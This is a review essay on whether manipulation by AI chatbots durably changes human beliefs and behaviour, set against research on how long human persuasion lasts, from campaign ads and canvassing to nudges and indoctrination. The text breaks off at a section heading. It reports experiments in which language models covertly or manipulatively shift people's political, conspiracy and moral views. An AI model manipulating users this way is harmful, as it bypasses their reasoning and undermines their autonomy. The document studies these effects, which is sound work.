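# Whether manipulation by AI systems effectively and durably changes human behaviour

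## What would it mean for manipulation to work, and to last?

An AI system, such as a chatbot or a recommendation feed, manipulates a person when it influences them by getting around their reasoning rather than by giving them reasons to examine, as honest argument does. Researchers mostly study this by having volunteers talk to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and measuring what changes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, a range of laboratory studies have found measurable changes in people's beliefs after such contact, but evidence on effects in real-world settings remains limited.

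Most of the harms that people fear from manipulation come from what people do, such as make a payment or cast a vote, rather than from what they believe. A change of mind that is gone within a week also usually matters less than one that lasts. So we need to know whether people act differently afterwards, and for how long. Researchers use the key terms in both questions in more than one way.

### Persuasion and its relatives

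Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour by communication. It includes both honest argument and manipulation. Manipulation works by bypassing or impairing the listener's reasoning. One form of it is deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, but a salesman can also manipulate a widower by playing on his loneliness without telling him anything false.

Coercion changes the victim's options rather than their reasoning, usually through a threat so serious that giving in is the only sensible course. A nudge is a deliberate change in how a choice is presented, without forbidding any options or making any much harder or more expensive to choose. A cafeteria manager nudges by putting the fruit at eye level. A surgeon nudges by quoting a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate, since some evidence suggests that more patients then agree to the operation.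 Whether the surgeon has also manipulated the patient is disputed. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms would make a nudge manipulative.

The broad use of "persuasion" comes from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). They describe it as a middle position between writers who count even force and threats as persuasion and those who keep the word for reasoned argument alone. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, uses the narrow sense in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). For him, persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation is its opposite because it bypasses that process by deceiving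 them. He adds that people often conflate the two, and links to El-Sayed and colleagues, who treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion.

Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Both camps distinguish giving reasons from bypassing them, but they disagree about whether "persuasion" covers one or both. They also differ in substance. Simon ties manipulation to deceit, while El-Sayed and colleagues also include exploiting biases and emotions, so a chatbot that shames a user with true remarks is manipulative under their definition but hard to classify under Simon's. Other AI researchers hold views between these two. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) contrasts persuasion, as open advocacy, with manipulation in pursuit of an objective that the user has no reason to suspect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats persuasion and manipulation as overlapping but not equivalent.

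The choice of word matters most when someone reports a success rate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has a section on "persuasion and manipulation" that counts any significant shift of opinion as a success, and the six models in one of its tests scored between 82.2% and 98.8%. Those scores don't distinguish shifts produced by sound evidence from shifts produced by trickery. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which reports experiments by Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because a participant may have been moved by manipulative remarks, honest ones or a mixture. A mixture is probably the normal case. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames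 the client's body in the same session.

Philosophers have not settled what "bypassing reason" means. Taken literally, the phrase fits hypnosis and subliminal advertising, as popularly imagined, but almost nothing that people do to each other in ordinary life. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a looser test, defining manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The usual objection, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are not hidden, yet most people would call them manipulative. Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that a person who recognises a guilt trip and gives in anyway has simply acted on a bad reason.

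The philosopher Robert Noggle looks instead at what goes wrong in the target. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argues that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that manipulation is the attempt to make them fall short. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand. This account covers guilt trips if the guilt is excessive, but it has trouble with plain nagging, which need not leave the target with any mistaken attitude. Noggle's 2025 "Mistake Account" tries to fix this by defining manipulation as inducing a mistake, and by counting it as a mistake to give in to pressure against one's better judgement. Critics doubt that pressure always works this way.

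The two theories have different consequences for experimental design. If manipulation has to be hidden, telling users that a chatbot is trying to sell them something mostly ends the manipulation, whatever the chatbot writes next. On Noggle's view, the disclosure may change little, and researchers can look for manipulation in the transcript by counting cues such as appeals to guilt or fear, as Akbulut and colleagues do.

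Neither theory settles whether a program with no intentions can manipulate anyone. If an algorithm tests thousands of notifications and keeps the ones that hold users longest, some philosophers would call the result manipulation and others only "manipulation-like". This disagreement matters little to the question of what happens to the user, and for how long.

### From a belief to a habit

A chatbot may change what someone thinks is true, what they plan to do, what they do once, or what they do every day without thinking. One of these can change without the others more often than one might expect.

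*Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025), a review of decades of psychology, defines an attitude as an overall evaluation of something and an intention as a self-instruction or decision to act. Both influence behaviour, but behaviour changes less than they do. Psychologists measure these changes with *d*, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the typical spread of individual scores; by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in strengthening people's intentions. Intentions changed by 0.66 on average, and behaviour then changed by 0.36. For physical activity alone, another analysis that Conner and Norman describe found a change of 0.45 in intentions and 0.15 in behaviour. The gap looks smaller for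 attitudes, which changed by 0.47 across 87 interventions, while behaviour changed by 0.38.

Counting people gives a similar result. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which 46% of people who intended to exercise did not. Most of this research concerns health, and people usually want to be healthier, so it doesn't directly show what happens after someone is tricked. It is still a good reason not to assume that participants who said they would donate did so.

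An attitude can guide a later act only if it lasts until then. In one study that Conner and Norman discuss, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people with stable intentions and at 0.27 among those with unstable ones (1 would be a perfect correlation). A manipulator who wants a vote in three weeks therefore needs the effect to last, while one who wants a card number before the chat ends does not.

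Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, describes habit in terms of learned associations that trigger an action automatically when a familiar cue appears. Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Form a Habit*, describe four stages: a person decides to act, carries out the decision, repeats the action and finally does it automatically. Only the last stage distinguishes a habit from a series of separate decisions. In two of the studies they reviewed, the median time to reach that stage was 59 and 66 days, and individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. In the study with the 59-day median, only 23% of participants reached it. The evidence is not strong, since 11 of the 20 studies in the review had a high risk of bias, and it covers healthy habits such as flossing. Still, habits form through repetition, so a single conversation with an AI can at most start one.

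### A changed person or a changed situation

Behaviour can also stay changed for reasons that have little to do with the person's mind. Frey and Rogers (2014), in *Persistence*, asked why the effects of some programmes outlast the programmes themselves, using a scheme to cut household energy use as their example. They found four ways this can happen. People may form habits, or come to think differently. The future costs of acting one way or the other may have changed, as when a household has already paid for an efficient boiler. Or something outside the person may keep reinforcing the behaviour.

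The first two routes change the person, and the last two change the person's circumstances. Suppose a chatbot talks someone into a two-year contract, and the enthusiasm is gone by the next morning. The customer has not changed in any lasting way but still pays every month. This is lock-in, where the consequences of one act persist after the influence behind it has faded. A follow-up survey of the customer's opinions would find no effect, while a check of their bank statements would find a large one. Both are correct measurements of different things, and a good deal of disagreement about whether AI influence "lasts" comes from confusing them.

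### How to read the experiments

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the treatment, here usually a conversation with a persuasive AI. The others form the control group, which often has a neutral chat instead. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them is probably due to the treatment. The meaning of that difference depends on what the control group did. In the DeepMind experiments, the control group read one-sided information cards, so the results measure how much more the AI persuaded people than the cards did, which is a harder test than a comparison with a neutral chat.

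In a made-up experiment, 30% of the treated group and 20% of the control group sign a petition. The difference is ten percentage points, or a 50% relative increase, which is the figure headlines tend to use. Because another sample would have given a slightly different result, researchers add a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions. With 500 people in each group, the interval runs from roughly 5 to 15 points. With 50 in each, it runs from about −7 to 27, so researchers can't rule out that the AI had no effect.

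Some papers report an odds ratio instead. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't, so they are 30/70, or 0.43, for the treated group and 20/80, or 0.25, for the control group. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or 1.7. A ratio of 1 means no effect. Odds ratios can make a small change in a rare behaviour look large. A rise from 1% to 2% gives a ratio of about 2, although only one more person in a hundred did it.

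Measuring persistence requires following up with the same people later, with no further persuasion by the experimenters in between, and some of them will not respond. Suppose 100 participants agree to give up meat, and a month later 30 are still doing it. If all 30 answer the follow-up survey but only 30 of the 70 who lapsed do, 50% of respondents will be abstaining when the true figure is 30%. A survey can also underestimate persistence, for instance if satisfied people see no reason to reply. The most serious problem occurs when the treated group and the control group lose different sorts of people, because randomisation then no longer ensures that the two groups are alike. Careful researchers report how many people dropped out of each group and check whether their conclusion holds under pessimistic assumptions about those people.

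### Retention and half-life

Retention is the share of the immediate effect that remains later:

retention = effect at follow-up ÷ effect immediately after the treatment

Both effects are differences from the control group, so that group also needs a follow-up. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the influence of a change in the news for the effect fading or persisting.

Here is a hypothetical example. Straight after a conversation, the treated group supports a policy by 12 points more than the control group. Sixty days later the gap is 3 points. Retention is 3/12, or 25%. If the effect decays exponentially, meaning that it loses the same fraction in every equal stretch of time, it also has a half-life, the time it takes to halve. Going from 12 to 3 takes two halvings (12 to 6, then 6 to 3), so the half-life is 30 days. In general, for an effect that falls from E₀ to E after t days:

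half-life = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(E₀/E)

Two measurements fit any number of curves, so they can't establish that the effect decayed exponentially. It may instead have dropped from 12 points to 3 within two days and then stayed there. Both curves give 3 points on day 60, but on day 120 the exponential curve predicts a gap of 0.75 points and the plateau still gives 3. Distinguishing between them requires several follow-ups. Noise adds to the uncertainty. If the confidence interval around the 3 points runs from 0 to 6, retention could be anything from 0 to 50%, even treating the 12 as exact.

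An average also doesn't show how the remaining change is distributed. If a 12-point effect shrinks to 3 points, everyone might have kept a quarter of the change, or a quarter of the people might have kept all of it. The second case is much better for a manipulator looking for a few reliable victims. A high percentage retained doesn't mean much by itself, since 90% of a one-point effect is smaller than 25% of a 12-point one.

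Some effects do not fall steadily. Research on schooling has found programmes whose benefits fade over the short and medium term but reappear much later. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Makes Educational Interventions Stick?* uses the phrase "social-policy dark matter" for this puzzle. A half-life estimated from the early follow-ups of such a programme would have put the late effect close to zero.

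## How long does influence between people last?

Most experiments by psychologists and political scientists on how people influence one another end on the day of the persuasion. When researchers follow up with the same people, they usually find that most of the effect has gone within days or weeks. A few kinds of influence last much longer, and researchers have proposed several competing explanations for why.

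### Campaign advertising

Early in 2006 Rick Perry, who was running for re-election as governor of Texas, let political scientists choose at random when his television advertisements would start in 18 media markets, and how heavily they would run. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) describes the experiment, which covered about $2 million of television and radio advertising. Callers polled voters in each market every day. Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the television ads ran, according to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. The following week the effect was −0.17 points, or practically zero. The radio ads had no significant effect. Television cost Perry less than $5 for each voter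 he won over, but the effect had faded before the primary in March.

*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) measured the effects of campaign ads by day, so it could show whether an effect disappeared overnight or over six days, which weekly figures can't. The researchers matched about 12,000 telephone interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign with the ads that had aired in each person's area. Per viewing, ads from the day of the interview had 38 times as much influence on voting preference as ads from the six weeks before. Half of an ad's effect was gone in about four days, and 5–10% was left after six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, half was gone in one or two days, and the researchers found essentially no sign of an effect after five days.

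The four-day figure is uncertain because the estimated half-life depends on the curve used. An exponential curve put it at 11 days, while a power function, which falls steeply and then flattens out, put it at 2. Curves with a steep start and a long tail fitted the presidential data best, so a single half-life describes the pattern badly, because most of the effect vanishes almost at once and a small remainder fades slowly. The ads were also not randomised, and campaigns might have bought more airtime where opinion was already moving their way. However, the ads had no effect on people who said they never watched television news, and the randomised Texas experiment found the same quick decay, which makes that explanation less likely.

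A short-lived change in preference can still affect a vote if it happens just before the election. When Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with county election returns instead of interviews, ads from the day before the election had about 28 times the impact of earlier ones. They estimate that George W. Bush gained 0.64 points in the closely fought states from a modest advertising lead in the final week. In the 2010 race for governor of California, Meg Whitman outspent Jerry Brown by $140 million to $25 million, mostly on summer advertising. She led until mid-September but lost soundly. Hill and colleagues conclude that in races below the presidency, a campaign can win votes temporarily but not lastingly.

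If persuasion continues, the small effects left over from earlier messages add up. Hill and colleagues simulated a presidential candidate who runs twice as many ads as the opponent for six weeks. On election day, the remaining effect of the first five weeks of ads was about as large as the whole effect of the last week's. Weekly polls of such voters would show a stable change of opinion, which an observer might mistake for a lasting one, but most of it would disappear soon after the ads stopped.

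Written arguments seem to have longer-lasting effects, at least among people who agree to read them for a survey. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tested five newspaper opinion pieces and found shifts of about half a point on a seven-point scale. Roughly half of the change disappeared within ten days, but the rest remained after a month. Repeating a message seems to prolong its effect only temporarily. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* describes a study of 2,588 people who received either one or three messages about climate change. Three messages were initially no more persuasive than one. A week later, 83% of their effect remained, compared with 32% for a single message, but after eight weeks the groups were level, with 6–8% of people still persuaded.

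### Conversations on the doorstep

Deep canvassing is the best-known case of a brief conversation with an effect that lasted months. A volunteer knocks on a stranger's door, asks what they think about a contested issue, listens without judgement, and trades personal stories with them. The journal *Science* retracted an early study of the method, by LaCour and Green on canvassing about same-sex marriage, after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and a colleague found irregularities in its data.

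Broockman and Kalla (2016) then tested the approach themselves in Miami, on attitudes to transgender people. They recruited 1,825 voters through what looked like a general opinion survey, and assigned households at random to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. The 56 canvassers reached 501 people. In the conversation about transgender people, which took about ten minutes, voters explained their views, watched a video with arguments from both sides, and talked about a time when someone had judged them for being different. Afterwards they felt about 10 points warmer towards transgender people, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the recycling group did. The two groups still differed in every survey up to the last one, three months later.

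The experiment also directly compared the conversations with advertising. Six weeks after the conversations, the researchers showed everyone an attack ad against a law that protects transgender people from discrimination. Support for the law fell in both groups but had recovered by the three-month survey. Most of the conversations' effect lasted, with a gap between the groups of 0.36 points before the ad, 0.40 just after it and 0.30 at three months, on a scale from −3 to +3.

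The evidence about the law is weaker than the evidence about feelings, though. The first two surveys found no difference in support for the law. A difference appeared at six weeks, when the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question, a change they had registered in advance. The difference at three months is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which is more lenient than a two-sided one.

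Larger trials have found smaller effects. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. In the experiment on unauthorised immigrants, some voters heard arguments and corrections of common misconceptions. Others heard the same and also exchanged stories with the canvasser, and a control group had a one-minute chat about something else. The arguments and corrections alone had no detectable effect, but the conversations that included stories raised support for more welcoming policies by *d* = 0.11 after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after about four and a half months.

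Taken at face value, these estimates imply that 73% of the effect measured in the first week lasted. They are far too noisy for the exact figure to mean much, and nobody measured the effect on the day itself. People in the control group strongly supported 29% of the policies they were asked about, compared with 33% among those assigned to the full conversation, including people who opened the door and then ended it early. Measured in the same way, the effect in Miami had been about twice as large. Canvassers who used the method by telephone to change attitudes to transgender people got half the effect of the doorstep version.

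Other campaigns have had effects that faded or that their organisers did not want. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) found that deep canvassing on jail policy increased support for reducing the number of people in jail a week later, but the effect held up poorly against a counter-message and had weakened by six months. Panagopoulos and Krasno (2026) studied conventional canvassing against campaign finance reform and found signs of reactance, with canvassed voters becoming more favourable to reform. Four to seven months later, those voters still thought the issue more important than other voters did.

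These experiments measured survey answers, and none of them tracked how participants voted. Kalla and Broockman are themselves pessimistic about ordinary election campaigns, warning in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* that voters have often forgotten early persuasion by election day.

### Explanations of persistence

The most influential explanation is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1986. In this model, people who care about a topic examine the arguments and store the resulting opinion in long-term memory. Those who don't care go by superficial cues, such as how many arguments there are or how credible the speaker seems, and their opinions are more likely to fade. A related theory distinguishes people who update their opinion of a candidate as they learn more from people who form one only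 when asked, using whatever they remember.

Hill and colleagues review several tests of these ideas. In one, by Chong and Druckman, strong arguments about urban growth changed people's opinions, but most of the change was gone after 21 days. The change lasted only in the small group who scored highest on a test of how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Laboratory experiments by Milton Lodge and others seemed to show that most people keep a running tally, since participants judged fictitious candidates by all the positions they had read, including the ones they had forgotten. But those participants had read all the positions in one sitting. When Mitchell spread the same task over several weeks, which is closer to a real campaign, the latest position dominated each week's judgment.

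The advertising data also fit this explanation. Ads had larger but shorter-lived effects in minor races than in the presidential race, and on less educated voters than on moderately educated ones. We would expect this if people think less about minor races and pick up whatever they saw last. But this explanation is inferred from who changed and for how long, because Hill and colleagues did not measure how hard anyone was thinking.

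Deep canvassing fits the theory less well. Broockman and Kalla designed the Miami conversations to make voters think actively, but say they can't tell whether this is why the effects lasted. In the later immigration experiment, conversations that used arguments but no stories gave voters plenty to think about and had no effect. Kalla and Broockman now put more weight on defensiveness. People resist admitting that they were wrong, and a friendly listener with a story gives them less to resist. This would explain why voters' attitudes changed, but it is less clear why it would make the change last.

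*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* suggests a much simpler explanation, that large effects may last and small ones may not, however people process the message. Part of this pattern could be an artefact, because a small effect that loses half its size is soon too small for a survey to detect. The evidence above mostly counts against the idea that large effects really do last longer. Ads in the 2006 races had about five times the immediate effect of presidential ads but faded sooner, while the canvassing effect on immigration views was tiny and lasted for months.

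Occasionally an effect grows after the message has ended. Studying American soldiers during the Second World War, Carl Hovland's team found that a propaganda film had changed some opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people discount a message because they distrust its source, then forget the source sooner than the message. Consistent with this, Kelman and Hovland found in 1953 that reminding people of the source restored its influence. Later researchers often failed to reproduce the sleeper effect, but in 1988 Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues showed that it appears fairly reliably if people learn that the source is untrustworthy only after they have taken in the message. Those conditions are narrow, and none of the advertising or canvassing studies above found a comparable delayed rise.

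Commitment works through a person's own acts, since someone who has agreed to a small request may come to see themselves as the kind of person who agrees to such things. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their lawn. Only 17% of those approached for the first time agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a tiny sign on the same subject two weeks earlier. Later studies of this "foot in the door" technique found much smaller effects on average, and the 1966 experiment tested the effect over only two weeks.

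In one of the later canvassing experiments, Kalla and Broockman tested a version in which canvassers showed a video of a transgender woman's experience and neither told nor asked for personal stories. It worked just as well as the version with personal stories (*d* = 0.08 for both), so the conversations did not work by getting voters to persuade themselves by telling their own story aloud.

### Nudges and energy bills

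The remaining candidate is habit, which concerns behaviour rather than opinion. Webb and Sheeran found that actions change less than intentions do, and that intentions had less influence over things people do often and in a stable setting, where an existing habit can take over. Advocates of nudges hope to avoid this problem, since a nudge doesn't depend on a person's intentions.

Researchers disagree about whether nudges work at all on average. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens (2022) pooled the published experiments and reported an average effect of *d* = 0.43 and moderate publication bias. This bias arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published than studies that found nothing, which makes the published average too high. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for it with a different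 method and estimated an effect of 0.04. A third team estimated −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

The research-methods blog Data Colada objected that an average over such different interventions is meaningless. Maier and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They wrote, according to PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging* (2022), that results varied so much in nearly every domain that some nudges might well work even if the average one does not. In a later *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, they called the variation an important issue.

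Newer work does not support the high estimate. *Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 123 randomised trials, starts from the observation that many promising interventions do much less at scale. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) state their conclusion in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, again after correcting for publication bias.

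A very small average effect can still be real, however, and researchers have followed one for years. The American company Opower sends households reports that compare their energy use with their neighbours' and give tips for saving. *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2014) analysed three of its programmes, with 234,000 households in randomised groups. By the second year, the reports had cut electricity use by 0.7 to 1.0 kilowatt-hours a day per household, or about 3%. Because household use varies so much, this is a *d* of only about 0.05, close to the average that Maier and colleagues took as evidence against nudging.

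At first, households cut their use within days of receiving each report, then slid back. The drop after a quarterly report would have vanished in just over three months if another had not come. These swings became much smaller after the first four reports. After about two years, the utilities stopped the reports for a random subset of households. Those households' savings shrank by only 10–20% a year, and would take five to ten years to reach zero if the decline were linear. Households that kept getting reports saved 50–60% more than those whose reports had stopped.

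Allcott and Rogers thought that the savings lasted after two years of reports probably because of both habits and purchases, such as efficient light bulbs, that the utilities' records didn't capture. *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?* (Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues, 2026) separated the two using data from 38 field experiments. Because families who move take their habits with them but leave improvements such as insulation behind, the researchers compared treated and untreated homes after the original residents had left and the reports had stopped. Most of the savings stayed with the house. The effect therefore lasted largely through lock-in, from things that people bought while the reports held their attention.

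### Prisoners, converts and schoolchildren

Chinese captors in the Korean War had far more control over American prisoners than any of these persuaders had over their audience. They separated prisoners from their leaders, controlled their mail, and made them attend lectures, criticise one another in groups and write confessions, in some cases for more than two years. The press called it brainwashing. Edgar Schein, a psychologist who interviewed prisoners on their release in 1953, concluded that the captors had obtained a good deal of collaboration but very little conversion to communism. Of the several thousand American prisoners who survived, 21 refused to go home, and most of those later left China.

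Much of that collaboration was a response to coercion. A hungry man who signs a peace petition to get better treatment has changed his behaviour but not his beliefs, so he has no reason to continue once he is free. The captors still got things they could use at the time, such as signatures and broadcasts.

In the 1970s and 1980s, many parents believed that the Unification Church (the "Moonies") had brainwashed their children. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the British sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who had attended the Church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About nine in ten never joined for more than a few days, and no more than about one in twenty was still a full-time member two years later. All of them had been interested enough to attend, so the rate among the general public would have been far lower.

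Barker's figures are more consistent with a process in which a few people find something they want and the others leave. They are hard to reconcile with a technique that overpowers anyone exposed to it. Even so, recruiting one guest in twenty may be enough for an organisation that can keep inviting new ones, and the people who stayed had their lives transformed.

The clearest evidence of lasting indoctrination comes from Nazi Germany. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 in which 5,300 Germans from 264 towns and cities answered questions about Jews. People counted as committed anti-Semites if they gave extreme answers to three of these questions, such as whether Jews are partly responsible for their own persecution. Among people born outside the 1930s, 3.6% met this standard. The share was 5.8 percentage points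 higher among those born in the 1930s, after adjustment for education and other differences. This group was 6 to 15 years old when the regime fell, more than 50 years before the surveys.

This was not an experiment, and birth cohorts differ in more than their schooling. Older Germans are generally more anti-Semitic than younger ones, and when Voigtländer and Voth left out everyone born after 1949, the difference fell to 3.9 points. Children of the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation at an impressionable age. Nobody asked these people the same questions in 1945, so the survey can't show how much of the effect lasted, though most of it had faded if, for example, half of them were fanatical anti-Semites then.

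Someone born in 1925 spent far more time in Nazi schools and the Hitler Youth than someone born in 1938, yet committed anti-Semitism is not unusually common among men born in the 1920s. Voigtländer and Voth think this is because the most fanatical of these men died in the war, many of them as volunteers in the Waffen-SS, which had very high losses. Two of their findings support this. Committed anti-Semitism is unusually common among women born in the 1920s, and fewer men of that generation appear in the survey in places with a record of anti-Semitic violence.

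### What the lasting cases had in common

Control of the surroundings does not explain the difference by itself. The captors in Korea controlled almost everything in a prisoner's day, which is effective at producing obedience while it lasts, but their influence mostly ended when the prisoners were released. The prisoners went back to families and newspapers that contradicted what they had heard. Young Germans also met contradiction in 1945, at least officially, but they kept more of what they had been taught.

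Pupils in Nazi schools were also much younger. Adults in a prison camp or at a weekend workshop arrive with opinions, friends and a way of life to return to, whereas a six-year-old has little to compare the teacher with. Voigtländer and Voth cite research from several countries showing that even preschool children favour their own group and dislike others. But the effect of age can't be separated here from the effect of duration. Nazi schooling could last up to twelve years, while a prisoner's captivity lasted two or three years and a church workshop a few days, and no one has varied age or duration while holding the other fixed.

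Outside politics, the energy reports are the best evidence that longer exposure makes influence last longer. Savings faded four to eight times more slowly after two years of reports than between the first few. The climate messages came only days apart, and the advantage of receiving three instead of one was gone in eight weeks. Perhaps messages have to continue for months rather than days to have a lasting effect, or perhaps the extra time mattered only because it gave people more chances to buy a new refrigerator.

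Prior agreement may matter as much as any of these. Voigtländer and Voth compared districts by how many votes anti-Semitic parties had won there between 1890 and 1912. In the third of districts with the least support, a little over 2% of people in the modern surveys were committed anti-Semites, against nearly 8% in the third with the most. The extra prejudice of the Nazi-era generation was also greatest where those parties had been strong. They found much less evidence that exposure to Nazi media or the strength of the local party organisation made a difference. Voigtländer and Voth's explanation is that people absorb what confirms their existing beliefs. If they are right, the captors in Korea were at a disadvantage, because they were preaching communism to American soldiers. But parents and neighbours in the old anti-Semitic districts could also have kept repeating the message after 1945,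 in which case some of what looks like a lasting effect of school comes from continuing to hear the message at home.

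## How long do opinions changed by an AI stay changed?

When a chatbot changes people's opinions in an experiment, more than half of the change is usually gone about a month later. A small part can last much longer, and in the longest follow-up so far, some of the change remained after a median of ten months. The main exception is an early experiment on conspiracy theories, in which the effect did not measurably fade in two months.

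### Conspiracy theories

For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one statement, and participants rated how true it was from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 60% of participants to a conversation in which the model tried to refute their evidence. The rest chatted with it about a neutral topic. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations took about eight minutes.

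Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group. About 27% of treated participants ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers asked again ten days and two months later and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their initial belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points, about three quarters of its original size.

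The immediate effect that Costello and colleagues found was probably on the high side. Their second experiment, with slightly different questions, found a drop of 12.3 points. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which AI conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Costello and colleagues reported reductions of 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations in their two experiments. The effect they found was only about 6 points among people who said the theory was extremely important to them.

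### Political opinions after a month

Political opinions have proved less stable. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. In one experiment, a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points, or 41%, further than a 200-word message by the same model, which implies that the conversation moved them about 10 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, 36% of the effect remained in one set of chats and 42% in another, or about 4 points.

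Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied candidates instead of policies. In their American experiment, a chatbot argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and the researchers compared the two groups. The chatbot moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, took this as evidence against the suspicion that such shifts are too volatile to matter.

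The figure of a third depends on an unusual calculation. Lin and colleagues tested how well each participant's change in opinion during the conversation predicted their change at the follow-up. A slope of 1 would mean that all of the change lasted, and 0 that none of it did. The slope was 0.34, or 0.25 assuming that the 16% of participants who missed the follow-up had returned to their original opinions.

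This method can find small lasting effects that a direct comparison of the groups would miss, but it can also make careless answers look like persuasion. Suppose someone's real answer is 50, but they carelessly click 40 before the conversation. They will probably answer about 50 afterwards and again a month later, which looks like a lasting change of 10 points. Lin and colleagues adjust for the first answer, but this does not remove the problem, and they justify the method with simulations in which the first two answers contain no such errors.

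A direct comparison of the two groups at the follow-up avoids the problem and suggests that 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, but this is not significantly different from zero. The effect on stated votes for Harris was about 3 points both immediately and at the follow-up, while the effect on stated votes for Trump fell from 2.2 points to almost zero. A quarter to a third is a reasonable estimate of how much remained, but this experiment can't rule out that the effect on candidate preference had disappeared.

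Several smaller follow-ups found similar results. In *Deep canvassing using AI*, a chatbot acted as the canvasser in a conversation about immigration with American adults. It increased support for pro-immigration policies by *d* = 0.15 and reduced prejudice by 0.13, and 30–40% of these effects remained five weeks later, in the middle of the 2024 election. The figure for Kalla and Broockman's human canvassers was 73%, but that is a share of the effect measured in the first week, not on the day of the conversation. The absolute effects after about a month were similar, at roughly 0.05 for the AI and 0.06 for the canvassers.

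Velez and colleagues ran a side experiment in which they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. The chatbot presented social media favourably to half of the participants and gave the other half a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 60% of this effect remained after three weeks.

Persuasion can also change how sure people are of an opinion. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told a model to either strengthen or weaken participants' existing views on issues such as housing and immigration. The model made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but the study found no evidence that it could make them more confident.

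*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot's influence on moral judgements, measured on the researchers' index, grew from 0.11 on the day to 0.13 two weeks later. This is weak evidence that the effect lasted and hardly any evidence that it grew, because only about 50 people took part and the result at two weeks was barely significant (*p* = 0.043) after the researchers removed two outliers.

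### Eighteen weeks

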